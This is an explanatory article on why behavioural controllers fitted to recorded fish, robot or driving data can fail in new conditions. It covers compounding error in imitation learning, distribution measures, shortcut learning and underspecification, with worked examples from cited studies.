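# The sim-to-real gap in behavioural simulation: why controllers that match recorded data can fail in new conditions

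## What it means for a simulation to match recorded behaviour

Behavioural simulation uses computer models to reproduce how animals, robots or people move and respond to one another. A behavioural model is a set of rules, or a trained network, that determines what an agent does next, given its situation. Engineers call the model a controller or a policy when it drives a simulated fish or a physical robot, for example. Researchers usually fit these models to recordings and judge them by how closely the simulated movement matches the recorded movement. A controller can match the recordings very well and still fail outside the simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in reality under the same controller.

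In *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming*, Calovi, Litchinko and colleagues (2018) filmed pairs of rummy-nose tetras, a schooling fish about 3 cm long, in a round tank with a radius of 25 cm. They fitted a mathematical model to the tracks, and the simulated pairs kept roughly the same distances from each other and from the wall as the live ones. Someone who then simulated a pair in a tank with a radius of 35 cm would need to know how far to trust the result.

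We can't tell from the recordings how pairs would behave in a tank of another size, because Calovi and colleagues filmed pairs only in the 25 cm tank. They filmed single fish in three tanks, with radii of 17.6, 25 and 35.3 cm. Encouragingly, a fish's turning depended on its distance and angle to the wall in the same way in all three, but the strength of the response differed. They set it at 0.40 radians in the smallest tank, 0.12 in the middle one and 0.10 in the largest. If a model fitted to the middle tank were used unchanged in the smallest, its simulated fish would turn away from the wall less than a third as strongly as they should. Calovi and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest tank's tighter curve. The fish in that tank were also longer on average (35 mm against 28 mm in the middle tank), so curvature may not be the only cause.

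The condition is everything that stays fixed during recording, including the arena or tank, the lighting, the group size and the kind of partner. A fit describes behaviour under the condition in which the data were recorded, and claims about other conditions need an argument or a test.

### From film to simulation

The first step is to track the fish. Calovi and colleagues filmed pairs from above at 50 frames per second and used a program called idTracker to locate each fish in each frame and tell the two apart. One overhead camera cannot measure depth, which alone puts an uncertainty of about 3.5% on lengths. The tracks then need cleaning. Papaspyros, Escobedo and colleagues (2024) reused these recordings to train a network in *Predicting the long-term collective behaviour of fish pairs with deep learning*. They cut the stretches in which fish swam slower than one body length per second,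 deleted implausible jumps and filled the gaps with straight lines. From 15 hours of video they kept about 4 hours of pair trajectories. Removing resting fish is sensible for a study of social interaction, but it means the model cannot learn from these data when a fish will stop.

The next job is to turn the tracks into states and actions. A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation, and an action is what the fish does in it. Tetras swim in kicks, each a short burst followed by a glide. They kick about twice per second and do most of their turning at the start of a burst. Calovi and colleagues therefore treated each kick as one decision. Their state holds the distance and angle to the wall and the distance, direction and relative heading of the other fish, and their action is the change of heading. Their recordings of pairs contained around 200,000 kicks. Papaspyros and colleagues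 instead divided time into steps of 0.12 seconds. Their state has eleven numbers (position, velocity and wall distance for both fish, plus the distance between them), and their action is the acceleration over the next step.

Fitting means choosing the model's free parts so that states lead to the right actions. Calovi and colleagues wrote the change of heading at a kick as a sum:

δφ = δφ(random) + δφ(wall) + δφ(attraction) + δφ(alignment)

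Each of the two social terms is a product of three curves, one for the distance to the neighbour, one for its direction and one for its relative heading. To find the curves, the researchers grouped kicks made in similar situations, averaged the measured turn in each group, and adjusted the curves to minimise the squared differences from those averages. In the fitted model, a fish turns away from a neighbour closer than about 3 cm. Alignment is stronger than attraction up to about 7.5 cm, and attraction is stronger beyond that.

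The last step is the rollout, a simulation in which the model's own outputs become its next inputs. Papaspyros and colleagues started two simulated fish on a five-step snippet of real trajectory and ran the program for 500,000 steps, or 16.7 hours of swimming. At each step, the program draws the acceleration at random from a fitted distribution, because a live fish in the same spot does not do the same thing twice. If a move would carry a fish through the wall, the program discards it and draws again. Without this rule, Papaspyros and colleagues report, the fish in the hand-written model escape from the tank within seconds or a few minutes. Some of that model's good agreement on wall distance therefore comes from the rule rather than from the fitted response to the wall.

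### Hand-written rules and trained networks

Most hand-written models of schooling combine repulsion at close range, alignment at middle range and attraction further out. The simplest version gives each behaviour its own zone. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) includes one such model in a comparison of fish models tested with a robot among live guppies. Its zones reach out to 2, 6 and 10 cm, and the simulated fish swims at a constant 6.3 cm per second. The model is simple enough to work out by hand that the fish will align with a neighbour 5 cm away. A weak point is just as easy to find, because the response changes abruptly at 6 cm and no live guppy has a boundary there.

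Hocke and colleagues also trained a network on recordings of guppy pairs. It takes as input the distances to the walls all around the fish and the position of the nearest neighbour, and it outputs a table of probabilities over combinations of forward speed and turning speed, from which the program draws one. They trained it by behavioural cloning, which means fitting a controller by supervised learning to copy recorded actions. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to what the real fish did. Researchers therefore do not have to decide beforehand whether guppies align, but they cannot look up the alignment rule afterwards. Papaspyros and colleagues concede that they cannot recover the interaction functions from their own network either.

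The contrast between hand-written models and neural networks is less sharp than the labels suggest. Calovi and colleagues took the shape of the curves in their hand-written model from data. Papaspyros and colleagues built some biology into their network by hand, giving it a memory of five steps because that spans about one kick. Hand-written models are also not always fitted to data. Hocke and colleagues did not tune their zone model to guppies, and they warn against judging zone models in general by its poor performance. Networks are more flexible, which makes it easier for them to match recorded data. Hocke and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model may fit any dataset without containing a causal hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

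### One-step error and distributions

"Matches the data" can mean that the model has a low one-step error, so it predicts the next movement well when given the true recorded past. Fitting usually minimises some version of this error, which takes little compute to calculate. But every prediction starts from the recorded past, so the score doesn't show where the model would drift if it ran on its own predictions.

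Matching can also mean that a long rollout reproduces the recorded distributions of observables, the measured quantities used to compare model and reality. Papaspyros and colleagues used nine observables. Six describe a single moment: speed, distance to the wall, angle to the wall, distance between the fish, difference in heading, and the angle at which one fish sees the other. The other three describe how position, velocity and wall angle at one time relate to their values some seconds later.

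Comparing two distributions calls for a number, and the fish studies use two different ones. The Hellinger distance measures how little the distributions overlap. For probability densities F and G of the same observable x, Papaspyros, Theraulaz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the biomimicry gap in biohybrid robot-fish pairs*, define it as

H(F, G) = 1 − ∫ √(F(x) G(x)) dx

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose real fish spend 80% of their time near the wall and 20% in the interior, while simulated fish spend 50% in each. The overlap is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95, so H ≈ 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

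Many textbooks call this quantity the squared Hellinger distance and reserve the plain name for its square root, which here would be 0.23. Anyone comparing figures between papers has to check which one they are looking at. On the fish papers' version, Papaspyros and colleagues read values below about 0.1 as good agreement, 0.1 to 0.2 as fair, and above 0.2 as significantly dissimilar. They also split their 14 recordings of live pairs at random into two halves and compared the halves, which gave an average of 0.10. So a model that scores 0.10 on average is about as far from the fish as the fish are from themselves. The scale is lenient all the same. The simulated fish in the example visit the interior two and a half times as often as real ones, and they pass as good. (Two categories are very coarse, and finer ones could only raise the figure.)

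The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. With C(x) for the share of values at or below x, the version that Hocke and colleagues use is

W(F, G) = ∫ |C_F(x) − C_G(x)| dx

For two samples of equal size, W is the average absolute difference between their values after both samples are sorted and paired in order. If three recorded distances between fish are 4, 6 and 14 cm and three simulated ones are 7, 8 and 9 cm, the differences are 3, 2 and 5 cm, so W ≈ 3.3 cm, even though both samples average 8 cm. W has the units of the observable, which makes it easy to picture, but a gap in centimetres can't be compared directly with a gap in degrees. The Hellinger distance has no units, so it can be compared across observables, but it stays at 1 once two distributions stop overlapping, whether they are a millimetre or a metre apart.

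Neither distance depends on the order of events. If the frames of a rollout were shuffled, the distribution of speeds and both distances would stay the same. The three observables that compare different times are included to detect errors in the order of events.

### Reactions

In the most demanding sense, a model matches an animal if it reacts as the animal would to an intervention, such as an experimenter taking control of the animal's partner. Neither low one-step prediction error nor reproducing the recorded distributions of behaviour guarantees this.

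Two models can match the same recordings yet predict different behaviour in new conditions. Suppose two fish circle a tank in the same direction 90% of the time. One modeller assumes that fish B copies fish A. Another assumes that the fish ignore each other and both follow a faint current that nobody measured. Each can tune the model until the simulated fish agree 90% of the time, and in both models A's direction predicts B's equally well. If a robot that chooses its direction by coin toss then replaces A, B still matches the robot's direction 90% of the time in the copying model, but only half the time in the current model. The recordings could not distinguish the models because nobody had moved A independently of the current.

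In a real tank, two fish that each hug the wall will swim roughly parallel whether or not either responds to the other's heading. Calovi and colleagues therefore measured the social terms only on kicks made more than about 6 cm from the wall. This removes one known confounder by selecting data rather than by experiment. Kang, Escobedo and colleagues, who study the same species in *Decoding social integration in schooling fish using closed-loop real-virtual interactions*, state more generally that trajectories alone do not unambiguously reveal the causal interactions behind them.

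Another problem is that an intervention tends to create situations that the animals seldom created themselves, so the recordings contain little data on them. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is usually called distribution shift. The tetra pairs, for example, mostly stayed about 7.5 cm apart, and Calovi and colleagues had too few kicks beyond 28 cm to measure attraction or alignment. If a partner swims off to 35 cm, the formula still returns a turning angle, but no data support it.

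The type of test matters because of these problems. An open-loop test compares a model with recordings, and nothing outside the model reacts to what it does. Scoring one-step error is open-loop. So is comparing a rollout with recordings. The simulated fish react to each other, but both run the same model, and the recorded fish cannot react to them. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change its next input, and the partner that responds can be a live animal. Hocke and colleagues do this with a robotic guppy. *Interactions between real and virtual fish reveal the rules of collective swimming* (Laboratory of Theoretical Physics, 2026) describes a version without a robot, in which a projector shows a live fish a virtual companion and a model computes the companion's movements from the live fish's track.

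### Two directions of transfer

To transfer a controller from simulator to robot, engineers train it in simulation and then load it onto hardware. The errors lie in the simulated physics, sensors and motors. Transfer can also go from recordings of a real animal to a simulated one, in which case the errors lie in what the fitting extracted from the recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) calls these two directions sim-to-real and real-to-sim.

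The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds robot controllers by artificial selection. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) cites *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) for the term. The 1995 paper quotes an earlier warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

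Aljalbout and colleagues keep the term for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and define a separate performance gap for a given controller π:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the controller's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. One gap can be small while the other is large, because a robust controller may perform equally well in a simulator that is wrong in many details. Hocke and colleagues also run the same controller in the simulator and the real world, but they compare whole distributions of observables, so a simulated fish whose behaviour is right on average but varies too little still shows a gap.

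Using a robot to imitate an animal among live animals involves both directions of transfer. Papaspyros and colleagues call the resulting difference the biomimicry gap. It can arise because the model misses something in the animal's behaviour, the replica does not look right, or the robot cannot move as the model commands.

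## How small errors grow when a model runs on its own output

In a rollout, each output becomes part of the model's next input, so a slightly wrong movement puts the simulated fish in a slightly wrong place. If live fish seldom went there, the recordings contain little evidence about what to do next, and the next error tends to be larger. Engineers call this compounding error. The model's own errors move its inputs away from the training data, causing a distribution shift even if the arena, lighting and partner are the same as during recording.

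Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a person driving a car round the course in a racing game while a program records the screen images and steering angles. Linear regression then fits a formula that predicts the angle from the image. When the formula steers, the car comes off the track three or four times per lap. Overfitting is not the explanation, since the formula does almost as well on held-out images as on the training images. The person kept near the middle of the road, so the data contain few images from the edge. Once a small error takes the car there, the steering gets worse because the formula was fitted to few similar images. Testing on held-out images does not reveal the problem because they come from the same careful driving.

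More driving data of the same kind, in any amount, did not fix the failures. Instead, the formula was allowed to steer while the person supplied the correct angle for each image that came up, and the formula was then refitted. This reduced the failures almost to zero with the same number of examples from the person.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of time

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the harm these errors can do. Suppose the expert (whoever the model copies) acts for T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step off the road. Let ε be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let J be the expected total cost.

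The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first mistake, the model is in exactly the states the expert would be in, so its chance of a mistake at each step is the one measured on the expert's data. Added up over T steps, those chances come to Tε, and the probability of any mistake at all cannot be higher than that. After a mistake the model may be anywhere, and the data put no limit on how badly it does. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every step, for at most T steps. So

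J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.1, and the excess cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. A hundred separate predictions with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes.

The total reaches the full 10 mistakes only if all of the error falls on the first step, which then goes wrong 10% of the time, and the model can never recover. In milder cases, the number of mistakes still grows with the square of T at first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Given the correct previous item every time, the program would make 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. When it runs on its own predictions, the formula quoted in the paper gives about 4.7.

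Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for a model that has been corrected in the states it reaches itself. Here ε is the error rate in the model's own states, and the proof hands control from the expert to the model one step at a time. Compare a run in which the model acts for 40 steps before the expert takes over with a run in which it acts for 39. They differ in a single action. If that action is wrong, let the extra cost be at most u, given that the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up all T handovers gives

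J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If u is 1, the excess in the worked example is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier bound. This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover quickly. If a mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The model must also achieve the same ε in the states it reaches itself, where actions may be harder to predict than in the expert's states. Someone also has to supply the right actions for those states. A driver can do that, but a tetra can't tell researchers what it would have done in a place it never went.

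Both bounds assume that costs are limited, that the model runs in the same environment as the expert, and that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't. The actual cost can be lower than either bound. For a fish rollout of 500,000 steps with ε = 0.001, T²ε is 250 million, while the total cost cannot exceed 500,000, so the bound is useless if T is the full length of the rollout. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can continue to have consequences. In a small round tank that may be only seconds, because a fish that strays into the middle soon reaches the wall again.

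### Long runs without the square

The square is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the model that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The fish networks in the previous section were trained on losses of this kind. Foster and colleagues count rewards instead of costs. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

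J(expert) − J(model) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. T does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the runs last 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

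The proof uses the probability that the model and the expert differ anywhere in a run, instead of adding up errors step by step. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because their runs coincide until the first difference. Training with the logarithmic loss makes this probability shrink as 1/n, however long the runs are, provided that the same parameters govern every step. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the drop in performance did not grow with the length of the run.

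This theorem may not carry over to animals, because it requires the expert's true rule to be among the candidates, and a live fish does not do the same thing every time. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can again grow with T², and that interactive correction doesn't help in general. Another result in the paper is more encouraging for fish researchers, who compare distributions and have no reward to maximise. Even for a random expert, the model's distribution of whole runs approaches the expert's at a rate that does not depend on T. But this result also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. However much data it is trained on, a network whose input covers half a second of swimming can't represent a fish that reacts to what happened five seconds ago.

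### Continuous actions

A model's acceleration in centimetres per second squared will practically never match the expert's exactly, as a steering command such as "left" can. If any difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 even for a model that is off by a millionth, and the bounds above are not useful. Researchers have to measure the size of the error instead, and it then matters whether small deviations die out or grow.

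Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. They constructed a family of problems in which the expert is smooth and predictable and the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The learner has n recordings, does not know the dynamics and may use any method to choose a policy, but the policy must be simple. That means that it varies smoothly with the state, has no memory, and adds the same random noise everywhere, if it adds any. For every such method, there is a problem in the family on which the error in use is at least

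C · min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²))

Here H is the number of steps, C is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy may change from one state to the next. ε_n is, up to a constant, the error a learner can reach on the expert's own states. Ignoring the constants, an error of 0.001 on the expert's states could grow to 0.13 after 100 steps, since 1.05^100 is about 130.

The proof uses two worlds that look the same in the recordings. In both, the state has two parts, position along a line and distance from it. The expert stays on the line in this part of the data, so the recordings don't show how it would respond to a deviation. In the first world, a coupling between the two parts keeps deviations small, but a learner that copies the expert's actions along the line cancels that coupling. The learner must then choose its own response, where a number a sets how strongly it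 reacts to a deviation. With μ = 0.5 in the paper's construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first world and by a − 0.875 in the second. The deviation shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first world and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, so no value works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of the deviation by about 1.19 per step in either world, which makes it 31 times as large after 20 steps.

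Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a problem built this way. During one training run, the error on held-out expert data fell while the rollouts got worse, so using the held-out error to decide when to stop would have selected a worse controller. Random actions eventually did better than every trained policy, because the system settles down unless something pushes it consistently in the wrong direction. If the system is unstable without control, the lower bound is worse, growing as 2^H up to a cap, and it holds for every kind of policy when the state has enough dimensions.

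These examples are deliberate worst cases. They show that a low one-step error and stable dynamics don't guarantee a good rollout, but not how often real systems behave like this. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction for stable systems no longer works if the policy can have memory, change abruptly, or vary its randomness with the state. In their simulations, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning. With ordinary cloning, error growth stays roughly proportional to H if the expert's own states are spread out enough to show how the expert reacts to deviations.

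*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for two common practices in robotics. One is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions and carries them out without observing the state in between. In a system that is stable without control, this gives deviations time to fade before the policy can react to them wrongly, and the total error no longer depends on the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out, so the guarantee does not hold if it predicts eight actions and replans after the first.

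For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's movements during recording but store the action the expert intended, so the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. Some recordings must be free of noise, because the noise also shifts the average path. On a simulated running robot, this method did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, though the theory requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from disturbances.

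Chunking may not help a simulated fish. In the tetra network, the program adds acceleration to velocity and velocity to position. If a fish is 2 cm too far from the wall and all its later accelerations are those of a correctly placed fish, it stays 2 cm too far out. The system is therefore not stable in the sense the theorem requires. Calovi and colleagues' hand-built tetra model already works in chunks, because it fixes the direction, length and duration of a whole kick at once, but its fish still leave the tank within minutes when the simulation doesn't enforce the wall.

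### Fish pairs over fractions of a second and over hours

The tetra network lies outside the class of simple policies, since it has a memory of five steps and its randomness varies with the situation. Two of its seven layers are long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information forward from step to step. The output is a mean and a standard deviation for the acceleration in each of two directions. Papaspyros and colleagues compared its 16.7-hour rollout with the live pairs on their nine observables, and they ran the hand-built model for just as long. (They later used the network, without retraining, for five simulated fish and to steer a robot among live ones.)

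They found this design through an automated search of 82 network structures. Networks that gave only the mean acceleration predicted the next step very accurately, but the simulated fish varied less than live ones and did not develop realistic social interaction. A network without memory failed on all six single-moment distributions. Doubling the memory to ten steps did not significantly improve the results. The researchers selected the final network using the same kind of measure they later used to report its success, so some of the good agreement may come from the selection.

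The clearest contrast between short-term and long-term performance comes from a type of network designed to forecast pedestrians' paths. Papaspyros and colleagues report that it captured the short-term movements of the fish but failed at the wall in long rollouts. The Hellinger distance was 0.30 for distance to the wall and 0.40 for the angle to it, where anything above 0.2 counts as significantly dissimilar. They suspect that the next movement depends on more of the past than this network takes into account. The network also lacked some inputs that the tetra network had, so they expected it to do badly at the wall. A good short-term fit can therefore go with a bad rollout, but this comparison does not show how much of the failure came from compounding error and how much from missing information.

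The tetra network and the hand-built model did about equally well overall, but had different weaknesses. In live pairs, the leading fish usually swims about half a body length from the wall and the follower about 1.2 body lengths from it, because the follower cuts the corner. The network reproduced those two distances, whereas the hand-built model put both fish at about the same distance from the wall most of the time. The hand-built model was nearly perfect on the distance between the fish, which was the network's worst single-moment observable (a Hellinger distance of 0.13). The network's fish also spent too much time in the interior of the tank. This may be how compounding error appears in a small closed arena, where a simulated fish can't drift far but can spend too long in places that live fish rarely visit.

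Neither model reproduced the sudden U-turns that live fish sometimes make, and neither captured well how a fish's movement relates to its earlier movement. A tetra that follows the wall keeps returning to the same place, so its velocity is related to its velocity several laps later. In both models this relation faded too quickly and showed no more than one clear oscillation. Papaspyros and colleagues also measured how similar a fish's angle to the wall is to its own angle some seconds later, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For live fish, the value fell to about 0.2 within 6 seconds and stayed there. In the hand-built model it never dropped below about 0.6, presumably because the simulated fish follow the wall without turning back. In the network it fell to zero, because the simulated fish cross the tank too often.

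All these comparisons used the rule that discards any move through the wall. To test how well the network alone kept the fish inside the wall, Papaspyros and colleagues switched the rule off and ran 30 simulations of 6,000 seconds each. In 60% of them, the fish stayed in the tank or very close to it throughout. In the other 40%, they left after about 3,000 seconds on average. This is far better than the hand-built model's result, but the main rollouts were ten times as long. If fish leave at a constant rate, the chance that they stay in or near the tank for 60,000 seconds without the rule is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

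The researchers repeated the test with networks trained on less data.

| Share of the data | Pair trajectories | Typical time before leaving the tank | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours | 3,000 s | 25,000 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 3,000 s | 25,000 |
| 25% | 1 hour | 500 s | 4,200 |
| 12.5% | 30 minutes | 75 s | 625 |
| 5% | 12 minutes | 50 s | 420 |

The times are not quite comparable. Those for 25% of the data or less are medians over all 30 runs, while the 3,000 seconds for the full data is the average for the minority of runs in which the fish left. Most runs with the full data lasted the whole 6,000 seconds, so the real drop is steeper than it appears in the table.

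The Hellinger distances, measured with the wall rule on, show a similar pattern. They hardly changed when the researchers cut the data to 37.5%, but grew much larger at 25%. At 25% and below, the results also depended heavily on which part of the recordings was used for training. Four hours was therefore more than enough for this network in this tank, and the errors that remain with the full data set probably don't come from a shortage of recordings from the same tank.

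## Why different rules can fit the same recordings

More recordings from the same tank may also fail to show which rule the fish follow. If two quantities never changed separately during filming, or a situation never came up, rules that differ only on that point fit the data equally well. This is called underdetermination. It differs from compounding error because it affects even a model that reproduces its recordings perfectly.

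### Two rules for one tank

Suppose one simulated fish in a round tank with a radius of 25 cm turns whenever it is more than 20 cm from the centre, and another turns whenever it is within 5 cm of the wall. In this tank, the distance from the centre and the distance from the wall always add up to 25 cm, so both fish turn in the same places. No recording from the tank could be used to tell the two rules apart, however long it was.

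In a tank with a radius of 50 cm, the fish with the centre rule turns 20 cm from the centre, which is 30 cm from the wall, while the fish with the wall rule still turns 5 cm from the wall. In a tank with a radius of 15 cm, the fish with the centre rule can never get 20 cm from the centre, so it swims into the wall without turning.

Mixtures of the two rules fit just as well. Choose any number a from 0 to 1 and let the fish turn when

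a·r − (1 − a)·w > 25a − 5

In a tank of radius R cm, the fish turns at a distance of 5 + a(R − 25) cm from the wall. Setting a = 0 gives the wall rule, and a = 1 gives the centre rule. In the 25 cm tank, the fish turns when its distance r from the centre exceeds 20 cm, whatever the value of a.

| a | Turning distance from the wall, R = 15 cm | R = 25 cm | R = 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wall rule) | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
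| 0.2 | 3 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.5 | never turns | 5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 1 (centre rule) | never turns | 5 cm | 30 cm |

Published networks can have this problem. The tetra network that Papaspyros and colleagues trained takes both the absolute position of each fish and its distance to the wall as inputs. They point out that position determines distance in a fixed geometry, but they included both because redundant inputs made the network perform much better. The data don't determine how much the network should rely on each. They also rescaled all positions to run from −1 to 1. If someone rescaled them again to fit a new tank, "20 cm from the centre" would become "80% of the radius", which corresponds to the row for a = 0.2.

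The two-tank example is an inferred risk, not a measured failure of that network. Live tetras seem to behave more like the wall rule, since the single fish that Calovi and colleagues filmed in three tanks responded to wall distance in the same way in each, and only the strength of the response differed.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot arm to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations on a table 80 cm high. The network controlling the arm received camera images and the hand's absolute position. As long as the table stays at 80 cm, the hand's absolute height and its height above the table differ by a constant, so a rule based on either could fit the demonstrations. The arm succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm but failed all 30 at both 72 cm and 90 cm. The researchers then manually shifted the height reading to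 cancel the change in table height, and the arm succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights. This shows that the network was relying on absolute height.

Removing the position input also helped. Without it, the arm succeeded in 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 at 90 cm with an ordinary wrist camera, and in 30 and 29 with two wide-angle cameras. The wide-angle cameras helped because the arm now had to get all the information it needed from the cameras. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, warn that permanently removing an input may deprive a robot of information that other tasks require.

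### Inputs that vary together

Table height never varied in those demonstrations, but even quantities that vary a great deal can leave the rule undetermined if they always vary together. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from images, gives the example of a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. A robot that finds the cup by looking for the bowl would succeed in every training case.

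Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained a robot on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they gave it the second task's instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first task. Three other policies, trained on a collection of more than a million robot episodes, behaved similarly in simulation. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they picked up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

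Xing and colleagues measure how closely viewpoint and task are tied in the data, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the value is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of the viewpoints and of the tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, combined freely, C is 8 and the value falls to a third. If both datasets contain the same viewpoints and tasks in the same proportions, the tie disappears. A million episodes can therefore leave the problem in place, because more data helps only if it brings the missing combinations. A biologist who filmed fish in a small dim tank and a large bright one would have two conditions but still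 couldn't separate the effect of size from that of light.

### Mistaking a consequence for a cause

An imitator can also rely on a signal that the action itself produces. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it need not learn to respond to pedestrians. When it drives the car itself, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

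Giving a driving network more information can make it better at predicting what human drivers do but worse at driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game, in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history had a lower error on held-out human driving (0.83 against 0.99) but nearly twice as many collisions when it drove the car itself (6.5 against 3.4). The likely reason is that people mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so repeating the last action is usually a good prediction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

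The tetra network also receives past movement, and a gliding fish is even more predictable than a driver. The network's memory still helped, probably because it indicates how far a fish is into a kick.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by intervening. They either let versions of the network using different subsets act and compared their rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where those versions disagreed most. Later work has mostly produced fixes for particular cases. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to steer a network towards the relevant part of the image.

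Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, conclude that the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and that no fix for a particular case has been shown to work on another. They also note a rival view that the real cause is the distribution shift produced by a model's own actions. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in the braking example, because the network's reliance on the light does damage only once its own actions control the light.

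Guo and colleagues prove that one version of the shortcut is always available. A large base model proposes a robot's movements, an operator takes over when they are wrong, and a small module learns the difference between the operator's action and the proposal. If the model proposes 3 mm and the operator moves 5 mm, the module could learn to add 2 mm. But if it receives the proposal as an input, it could equally learn to output "5 mm minus the proposal", which cancels the base model and replaces it. They prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, whatever the training set. This might not matter with unlimited data and a large enough module, but the module is small and operators take over only occasionally. Guo and colleagues withheld the proposal from the module, and with two hours of human data the success rate on a socket-insertion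 task rose from 10% to 53%.

### What the tracks leave out

Some causes of behaviour are missing from the recordings. In fish, hunger could be one. Suppose hungry pairs stay 10 cm apart, fed pairs stay 4 cm apart, and a dataset contains equal amounts of both. A model with no input for hunger can reproduce the distribution of distances perfectly by making every pair switch at random between 4 and 10 cm. If the experimenter then feeds all the fish, the live pairs will stay 4 cm apart, but the simulated pairs will keep switching.

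Fitted models make this kind of mistake easy, because they treat any variation their inputs don't explain as random. Papaspyros and colleagues describe the random part of their models as the spontaneous behaviour of the fish. Some of it probably is, but a lasting difference between individuals, or between mornings and afternoons, would be included in the same term, and distributions pooled over all fish would not reveal that difference.

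### Equally accurate networks that disagree

A person could write down the rival rules described so far. When the controller is a large network, which rule it learns can depend on details that nobody thinks of as choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

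A simple example is a hand-written model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the early data. Infections grow by about 10% per day with β = 1.1 and D = 1, and also with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But if the epidemic runs its course, the standard equations predict that infections will peak at about 0.4% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts searching.

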